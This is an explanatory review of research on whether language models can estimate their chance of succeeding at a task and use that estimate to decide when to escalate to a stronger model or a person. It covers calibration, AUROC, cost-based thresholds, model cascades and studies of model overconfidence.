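# Can language models judge task difficulty well enough to know when to escalate?

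## What it means for a model to judge difficulty and escalate

Escalation means handing a task, or a decision within it, from one language model to a stronger model or to a person. It comes up most with agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor and a command line. A small model costs less than a large one but fails more often, and a person's time usually costs more than either. Escalation lets the small model keep the work it can do and pass on the rest, provided there is a way to tell which work is which.

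Suppose a coding agent receives a report that a web application's login service is rejecting valid users. The agent can attempt the repair, call a stronger model, or stop and ask the engineer who filed the report. The choice depends largely on how likely the agent's own repair is to work. One way to estimate this is to ask the model for a percentage. That percentage is a self-assessment, meaning a model's estimate of whether it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. If the operator sets a threshold of 60%, the agent keeps every task with an estimate at or above it and escalates the rest. The right threshold depends on how bad a failed attempt would be compared with an escalation. Escalation overlaps with abstention, which means declining to answer, whether or not the model passes the question on.

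### Difficulty belongs to a model and its conditions

Difficulty here means how likely a given model is to fail a task under given conditions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) argues that difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. To measure it, the researchers had each model attempt the same mathematics and coding problems repeatedly, 50 times for the smaller models and 5 for a larger one. The share of correct attempts is the model's success rate on that problem.

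Human ratings are a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty scores derived from models' results with several human measures and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. Models can still rely on human ideas of difficulty when they judge themselves. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* describes a test of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and acting on the result. In the test, called the "Delegate Game", a model either answers a science question or passes it to a teammate. One model delegated more of the questions that people had rated hard, although it was no less accurate on them.

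Models also differ in which tasks they fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks written by practising engineers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%. Yet their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42, and they differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. On a task about job cancellation, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was less than half of Claude's, averaged 75.6%. Escalating a task to a model with a higher average score can therefore make the result worse.

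Some tasks are hard for models in general. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the identity of the task explains 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeds, and the identity of the model only 2.7%. The remaining two thirds or so comes from chance and from particular combinations of task, model and tools. A model that recognises only generally hard tasks will therefore miss those that are hard for it in particular.

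How difficult a task is for a model also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what text it sees and which tools it can use. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on the same 169 coding tasks in two configurations of a harness, with room for only about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of text at a time. The model solved 43 tasks in the plain configuration and 72 in one that shortened old tool results and interrupted repetitive work. The gap nearly closed when the model had room for much more text. No single harness is best for every model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the harness affected the pass rate only in particular pairings of harness and model, and that the direction of the effect varied between models.

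Difficulty also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each task. It earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but all five times on only 9. An agent with one try at the login bug faces a harder task than an agent with five tries and a reliable way to check them.

### When the model makes its estimate

A self-assessment can come before, during or after the attempt. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed repair much like the login bug. Separate agents, built on the same model as the one doing the repair, estimated the chance of success at 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% when shown the finished patch. An agent told to look for bugs still estimated 85%.

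An estimate made before the work starts can avoid a doomed attempt entirely, but the agent has the least information then, only the report and perhaps a look at the code. During the work, it also has error messages and failed tests, and stopping saves the rest of the budget. Afterwards, it can inspect a complete solution and only has to decide whether to trust it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls the first kind of estimate in-advance confidence and the last after-the-fact confidence.

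More information raised the estimates in the patch example, but it can also lower them. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, models first forecast near-complete success and then lowered their forecasts as they went, though their final forecasts were generally still too high.

Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets the main model consult a second, typically stronger one. The main model tends to do so at all these moments: before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring the task done.

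### Why an agent might hand over

The agent might escalate the login repair for different reasons, and the reason affects who should receive it. The bug may be too hard for the agent, in which case a stronger model can help. The repair may need something that skill cannot supply, such as the password to the server where the fault occurs, and then a stronger model would not help. Or the repair may be easy but affect every customer's account, so somebody should approve it first.

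In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolate the case where an agent lacks access it needs. They took solvable bug fixes and altered the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only, so that the agent could proceed only if someone with higher privileges intervened. Other faults cleared on a retry. An agent can therefore make two mistakes that don't involve misjudging how hard the bug is. It can keep trying after its tool results have shown that it needs outside help, or it can escalate over an error that a retry would have fixed.

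High stakes make failure worse without changing the chance of success. An agent can be justifiably 95% sure that a database change will succeed and still have good reason to ask first.

In practice the other reasons seem to crowd out difficulty. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted half a million completed turns of Claude Code by why the agent had stopped:

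- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

None of these is a judgement that the task was beyond the model. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This may reflect some sense of difficulty, but it could equally be because complex tasks have more details to clarify.

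### Right on average, or right about which task

Estimates can be too high or too low overall, or they can put the tasks in the wrong order.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its observed success rates, so it succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Overconfidence is the amount by which its average predicted success exceeds its actual success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, measures overconfidence by averaging five estimates per task from each model and comparing that average with the share of the model's own repeated attempts that succeed.

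Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

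The two invented agents below each attempt ten tasks. To keep the table small, both solve the same four.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | solved | 92% | 50% |
| 3 | solved | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | solved | 85% | 10% |
| 5 | failed | 88% | 60% |
| 6 | failed | 80% | 55% |
| 7 | failed | 78% | 45% |
| 8 | failed | 75% | 35% |
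| 9 | failed | 72% | 25% |
| 10 | failed | 65% | 20% |
| **Average** | **40% solved** | **82%** | **40%** |
| **Overconfidence** | | **42 points** | **0** |
| **AUROC** | | **0.96** | **0.50** |

Pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures gives 24 pairs. Agent A gives the success the higher estimate in 23 of them, all except the pair of tasks 4 and 5. Agent B does so in 12, or half. Its average estimate matches the overall success rate of 40%, but that average is the same for solved and failed tasks.

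With a threshold of 50%, agent A escalates nothing and fails six tasks. With a threshold of 82%, it escalates five tasks, all of which it would have failed, and solves four of the five it keeps. Agent B also escalates five tasks if its threshold is 40%, but it would have solved two of those. It solves only two of the five it keeps, which is no better than the average result of choosing which five to escalate at random.

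Anyone with a record of agent A's past results can correct its estimates without changing the model, either by subtracting 42 points from each one or by raising the escalation threshold by 42 points. This doesn't work for agent B, because shifting all its estimates leaves the tasks in the same order, and a better order requires information that the estimates don't contain. An agent that estimated 40% for every task would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to escalate.

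A single score that combines the two properties can mislead here. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Agent A scores 0.36 and agent B scores 0.27, so B looks better even though it is the useless one. After the subtraction, agent A's score falls to 0.18.

Real estimates behave the same way. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes, to the after-the-fact estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated and observed success across groups of similar estimates, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling kept the estimates in the same order, so it could not raise their AUROC of 0.58, and they remained a poor guide to which patches would fail. The method also needs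 past outcomes from similar work, and a curve fitted to one kind of task may not suit another.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that separated two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. To measure it, the researchers had the model produce an answer, showed it that answer as a proposal, and read off the probability it gave to the option "True". P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will get the question right, estimated before it proposes any answer.

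The researchers trained models to produce P(IK). For each question, a model gave 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". Putting the relevant Wikipedia article before an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame raised the resulting score from 18% to 78%. Like agent A in the hypothetical table, a model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but had a mediocre Brier score of 0.19. Training on a wider mix that included arithmetic lowered the Brier score to 0.04.

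Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or mostly how hard a question is in general. They took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On average, each model gave scores about six points higher to the questions only it got right than to those only the other got right, so P(IK) depended slightly on what the particular model knew.

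Later work extended the question from single answers to whole tasks. Kaddour and colleagues define P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", for an agent that must read files, edit code and run tests. Barkan and colleagues ask for a new estimate after every tool call.

### Where the decision can come from

The model doing a task can decide for itself when to escalate. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, a smaller model runs the task and, without a fixed rule for when to do so, consults a larger one if it meets a decision it "can't reasonably solve". The larger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the smaller one resumes.

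A classifier outside the working model can decide instead. A router is a component that chooses which model handles a request. ChatGPT's optional Auto function switches from the Instant model to the Thinking model when it detects a more complex question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. In a cascade, the cheaper model works first, and a stronger one takes over only if the first result fails a test. That test may be an outside classifier or the cheaper model's own estimate. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as likely success, from a model's internal activations. They further blur the distinction between outside judgment and self-judgment, because a separate classifier reads a signal that comes from the model itself.

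Alternatively, a fixed rule can determine when to escalate. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets users set "ask" rules, which prompt for confirmation whenever the agent tries to use a named tool. A class-based rule covers a whole kind of task, such as sending every change to login code to an engineer, however easy the model thinks the change is. Overconfidence can't prevent escalation because the rule doesn't use the model's estimate of difficulty. But the rule also sends the engineer every one-line fix that the agent would have got right.

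## When handing a task over pays

The right threshold for escalating depends on how much is lost in each outcome. Escalating always takes money or time, such as the fee for a stronger model or half an hour of an engineer's work. Keeping the task avoids that if the attempt works, but if it fails, the loss can be far greater than what escalating would have taken.

### A helper who is always right

Suppose the engineer who receives the login bug always fixes it. The engineer's time costs $50, and a bad repair costs $200. If the agent has an 80% chance of success, keeping the task costs 20% of $200 on average, or $40, so the agent should keep it. If the chance is 70%, the average cost is $60 and escalating is cheaper. The break-even point is 75%. In general, the agent should escalate when its estimated chance of success is below this threshold:

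threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the estimates are calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%. The 60% threshold in the earlier login example would suit an operator for whom a bad repair costs two and a half times as much as asking.

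C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may reject an input instead of labeling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the threshold is 80%. The classifier should then answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, so an estimate of that chance has to be precise only near the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds that the penalty for rejecting must be smaller than the penalty for an error. Otherwise the threshold is zero or less, and the classifier should always answer.

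Estimating the costs can be harder than doing the arithmetic, partly because waiting has a cost too. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with cheaper, faster models that do not, using difficult mathematics questions. If waiting was free, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost at least one cent, but if waiting cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost at least $10. Waiting can also add to the cost of a handover. If customers cannot log in until an engineer is free, the engineer's hourly rate may be a small part of the total cost.

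### How a biased estimate moves the threshold

Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points on every task. This lowers its effective threshold by the same amount, from 75% to 55%, so it keeps every task with a true chance between 55% and 75% when it should have escalated them.

Suppose, for instance, that a repair's true chance of success is 60% but the estimate is 80%. The agent keeps the repair at an expected cost of $80, when the engineer would have cost $50. The $30 loss equals the cost of an error multiplied by the 15-point gap between the true chance and the correct threshold. A wrong decision therefore costs more the further the true chance is from the threshold.

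An underconfident agent, by contrast, asks for help it does not need. If it underestimates its chance of success by 10 points, its effective threshold is 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. As with agent A earlier, an operator can cancel a known bias by moving the threshold, but only if the bias is the same on every task.

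### A helper who can fail

Most helpers fail sometimes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for a stronger model that succeeds with probability q. If the smaller model keeps the task, the expected cost is its own chance of failure times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the expected cost is the price of the handover plus the helper's chance of failure times the cost of an error. Escalating is cheaper when the smaller model's chance of success is below this threshold:

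threshold = q − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

Suppose a call to the stronger model costs $10, an error costs $100, and the stronger model succeeds 80% of the time. Escalating then costs an average of $10 plus 20% of $100, or $30. Keeping the task costs the same on average when the smaller model has a 70% chance of success, which matches the formula's threshold of 0.8 − 10/100 = 0.7. If the stronger model never failed, q would be 1 and the threshold would be 90%, so its 20% failure rate lowers the threshold by 20 points. The formula applies once the smaller model has finished its attempt. Escalating partway through also saves the rest of the work, which changes the threshold.

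Treating q as a single number is a simplification, because tasks the smaller model fails tend to be harder for the helper too. Shaikh simulated a helper whose success rate stayed at 90% regardless of task difficulty. Escalating 40% of tasks gave 96.0% accuracy, compared with 90.1% from escalating everything. Shaikh advises giving this margin no weight, because it comes from the fixed success rate.

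A test with real models shows how much q can vary. Shaikh gave 257 short programming tasks to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The small model solved 160 tasks and the large one solved 208, or 81%. The large model solved 96% of the tasks that the small one had solved, but only 54 of the 97 that the small one had failed, or 56%. The 81% average therefore overstates the large model's chance of success on a task that the small model would fail.

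### Difficulty is not the same as gain

When the stronger model's chance of success varies from task to task, the agent's own chance is not enough to decide whether to escalate. Consider two tasks on which the agent has a 30% chance. One requires knowledge of an obscure software library that the stronger model knows well, so its chance is 90%. The other starts from a bug report that leaves out essential details, and the stronger model's chance is 35%. Suppose escalating costs $10 and failing costs $100. A rule that escalates every task on which the agent's chance is below 70% would escalate both. Escalating the library task adds 60 points to the chance of success, which is worth $60, but escalating the bug report adds only 5 points, worth $5, which is less than the $10 fee. For the bug report, the agent would do better to ask the person who wrote it for the missing details.

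Escalating from the smaller model to the helper changes the outcome only if one of them would succeed and the other would fail. The gain from escalating is the chance that only the helper would succeed minus the chance that only the smaller model would. Escalating is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the penalty for escalating divided by the penalty for an error. The gain is zero for a task that both models are certain to fail, even though such a task is maximally difficult.

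*Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to predict this gain instead of the smaller model's errors. The researchers gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, 5,165 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, everyday situations and school science. The table compares their results on the held-out questions with those of Shaikh's programming test. The shares in which both models were right or both wrong, and the spoiled successes in the programming test, are calculated from the published totals.

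| Outcome | Qwen3, 4B then 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B then 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Rescue | 12.4% | 21.0% |
| Spoiled success | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Both wrong | 25.8% | 16.7% |

In the multiple-choice test, the larger model could correct only about a third of the smaller one's errors. Even with perfect error detection, about two thirds of the escalated questions would have been ones that the larger model also got wrong.

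Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on features such as the 4B model's answer probabilities and the length of the question. One predicts how likely the 8B model is to correct a wrong answer from the 4B model, and the other how likely it is to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The questions where the first probability exceeds the second by the most go to the 8B model. Escalating a quarter of the questions gave 67.6% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a classifier that predicts only whether the 4B model is wrong and 63.5% for escalating at random. Escalating half gave 69.4%, slightly better than the 68.9% from using the 8B model on every question, because the cascade kept some correct 4B answers that the 8B model would have got wrong. A version that used only the first classifier reached 68.7%.

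These advantages are small and come from one pair of closely related models, but they persisted when the researchers left a whole benchmark out of the training data. With half the questions escalated, predicting the gain still beat predicting errors by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Even a perfect self-assessment gives only the smaller model's chance of success, and the gain also depends on what the helper can do, which the smaller model may know little about.

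### Why longer cascades add little

A confidence score can pick out a model's failures accurately and still be a poor guide to escalation. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives an exact formula for this. Take a cascade of two models that are right with frequencies a and b. Compare escalating the least confident answers first with escalating the same number at random. Averaged over all possible escalation rates, the gain in accuracy from using the score is:

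a(1 − a)(AUROC for the first model − 0.5) − b(1 − b)(AUROC for the second model − 0.5)

Both AUROCs are computed from the first model's score. One measures how well the score separates the first model's successes from its failures, and the other how well it separates the second model's. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, the second is right 80% of the time, and the score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the first. If the score carries no information about the second model, the average gain is 7.2 points. If its AUROC for the second model is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.4 points, because the second model also fails on many of the questions handed to it.

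This matters for self-assessment because Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two equally large models suggested that much of what a model recognises may be how hard a task is in general.

Bouchard measured the effect with eight models, nine ways of scoring confidence, and five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and factual questions. A cascade of two models raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model on the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest.

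Overfitting is part of the reason. A longer cascade has more thresholds to set, and settings that work well on the questions used for tuning may not carry over to new ones. But when Bouchard tuned and tested the cascades on the same questions, which removes that problem, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the benchmarks.

Simulated confidence scores suggest that shared difficulty is another cause. Bouchard first built scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that depended on whether each model had answered correctly, but not separately on how hard the question was for the others. A third model then added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. Next, Bouchard mixed the error rate of the other seven models into the scores while holding the AUROC at 0.9, so each score predicted its own model's errors as well as before. The benefit of a third model disappeared.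 On the mathematics benchmark, escalating by score at the first stage went from 3.9 points better than random escalation to 1.1 points worse when shared difficulty was as high as the simulation allowed.

The real scores in the study had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 in the chosen two-model cascades. They were good enough to make one handover worthwhile, but rarely good enough to justify several in a row.

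### When the helper makes the same mistakes

Shared errors are a particular problem when the first model is confident, because a cascade keeps its confident answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, an inexpensive classifier, with three language models at grading essays, dialogue and chatbot replies against written criteria. Jev returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no explanation, while the language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) reason before grading. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev when they graded one criterion at a time.

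Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, with the grades the three language models had given in the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 grades (96.0%). If they had erred independently, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 94.8% of the time. For the confident errors of Perplexity's Decider, another classifier of the same type, the language models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time.

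Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. The correct answer was the grade from human raters, who disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases with several ratings in the datasets. The language models also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous, so disagreement among raters does not explain all of the overlap.

Cascades that started with Jev and passed uncertain cases to one of the three cheaper language models beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. But on seven of nine datasets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

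The result also changes how to count a confident error. Such an error looks like a failure of self-assessment because no reasonable confidence threshold would trigger escalation, but if the helper would have repeated it, escalating would have cost money and corrected nothing. The remedy is a helper that fails on different tasks. Such helpers may be easier to find in software, since Vrdoljak and colleagues found that two leading models with similar averages differed in which tasks they failed.

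### The thresholds that models use unprompted

An operator can set the threshold in code, but many agents decide for themselves whether to act or ask, and their behavior implies a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implied threshold in eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether readers would label Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

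Such a choice normally depends on both an estimate of success and a threshold. To isolate the threshold, the researchers supplied the estimate by including a short statistical finding with each case, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. For each model, they fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the implicit threshold. The last column below applies the formula for an always-correct helper in reverse to find how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be the best one.

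| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A value over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even for a prediction that is certain to be right. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would go from a very cautious agent to a very bold one without changing the instructions. Model size does not predict whether the threshold will be higher or lower, since the larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None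 of the eight is a leading model of late 2026, so the exact figures matter less than how far apart they are.

Whether a model escalates can also depend more on the kind of decision than on the chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested six of the models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the cases, and the accuracy figure had little effect.

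The researchers then removed the figure from the main tasks, so each model had to rely on its own sense of how accurate it was. They inferred this self-estimate from the model's escalation rate instead of asking for it. If a model escalated as often without a figure as it had when given one of 90%, they put its self-estimate at 90%. This assumes that the model applies the same threshold in both situations, so a change in caution would look like a change in confidence.

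By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments, so no single adjustment to its threshold could correct both errors.

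More overconfident models were not consistently bolder either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but one of the two most cautious thresholds. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated itself in most conditions but had the boldest threshold. An operator therefore has to measure overconfidence and boldness separately.

### Teaching a model the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They restored the accuracy figure to the prompt and told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost, given the stated accuracy.

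| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning, costs not stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stated costs helped Qwen3.5-9B much alone. Without reasoning, it made little use of the costs. With reasoning but no stated costs, it predicted better but escalated less, so it kept too many cases. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, possibly because OpenAI does not let users switch its reasoning off completely. Even with both, Qwen3.5-9B made the more expensive choice in about a fifth of cases and GPT-5-mini in about an eighth.

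Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, removed nearly all of the remaining errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations that multiplied the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the prompt) by the cost ratio. The model should escalate if the result exceeds 1. With an accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4, for example, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it should escalate. The trained model made the right choice every time for all combinations of dataset and prompt wording except one, where it scored 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

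When the researchers then removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still followed the steps it had learned and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model judged its own chances of success. The test used six cost ratios, and at most of them an invented accuracy figure in that range leads to the same decision as the true one. At a ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so the model keeps the task. At ratios of 8 and above, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it escalates. The exact accuracy often changes the decision only at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and there the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its chance of success.

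### Estimating and deciding are separate skills

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a model has an estimate but does not act on it. In the experiment, ten models could answer or skip questions. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned none, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt, from 0.1 to 100. Skipping therefore scored one point less than a right answer, and an error scored less by one point plus the penalty. With these differences, the familiar formula gives a threshold of 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100.

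The models almost never skipped a question, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, and telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer did not help.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with a simple rule that skipped a question if the model's stated confidence was below the correct threshold. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The models' confidence estimates thus contained useful information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

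But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by skipping every question. The rule corrected the decision about when to answer, but it did not improve the confidence estimates behind that decision. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers cleared even a threshold of 91% or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated confidence averaged 85%, still scored −0.46 under the rule.

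GPT-5-mini was tested in both studies but responded to stated costs in only one. This may be because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it an accuracy figure to compare with the costs, whereas Wang and colleagues left it to judge its own accuracy. Another possible reason is that models hand a decision to a person more readily than they leave a question blank.

Of the two skills, applying a threshold is much easier to supply from outside the model. A line of code can do it exactly, and an operator can change the costs without retraining anything. But the code still needs an estimate of the chance of success on each task, which the model has to provide if the operator has no other source.

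## Estimates made before the attempt

To test estimates made before the attempt, researchers show the model a task, ask how likely it is to succeed, and then run the task separately to see whether it does. In *Blind Spots*, the model sees the written instruction for a command-line task, but not the computer it would work on, and replies with a number between 0 and 1. Barkan and colleagues tell the model not to solve the problem yet and warn that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake", which encourages caution without mentioning overconfidence.

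The number of attempts at each task affects the scoring. *Blind Spots* uses up to 32, so an estimate of 70% can be compared with the model's success rate on that task. Barkan and colleagues run each task once, and with a single attempt, luck limits the AUROC of even a perfect forecaster. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on half its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, and gives those figures as its estimates. A random success comes from the easier half 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the harder half 80% of the time. If we pair a random success with a random failure, the success has the higher estimate 64% of the time. Another 32% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is only 0.80 even though every estimate is right.

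### Models that solve the task while estimating

This procedure can fail with reasoning models on short tasks. A model may work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in the result. The estimate then comes after the attempt, which the operator has already paid for.

Barkan and colleagues prevented this by setting the reasoning budget to zero for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. Their results therefore describe these models without an important ability. Longer tasks avoid the problem, because a model can't repair and test a whole code repository through reasoning alone. In a later experiment with such tasks, they left reasoning on for some models.

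Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no, and a simple detector searched their replies for signs of a worked solution, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases that announce a result. On one set of mathematics problems, models with reasoning training often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

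If a model can solve a problem in a few seconds, the most efficient way for an operator to decide whether to escalate may be to let the model try and then ask how sure it is. But a good score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model would predict its success on a repair that takes an hour.

### Short programming tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, where each task is to write a Python function that fits a written description. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

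Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance.

The researchers also ranked the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks of programming, science and general knowledge. Among the Claude models, each more capable model was less overconfident, and AUROC tended to rise with capability. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The Claude models' AUROC started low, however, and most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models on that measure. An operator who switches to a more capable model can therefore expect it to solve more tasks, but not necessarily to make better forecasts.

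### Learning from nine contracts

A model that overestimates itself might become more accurate after seeing itself fail. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar if its code was correct and lost a dollar if not. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether its code had passed. They also instructed it to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

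The contracts came from two pools: 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. A series of nine contracts can arrange solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the researchers ran each arrangement once. Half of all contracts were solvable, so a model would break even if it accepted every contract or declined every contract. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract on average.

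This is an easier test than most real escalation decisions. The models had either all solved or all failed each task, so a model only needed to recognise what is hard for models in general, not for itself in particular.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success on more than half of the contracts, even after failing many of them.

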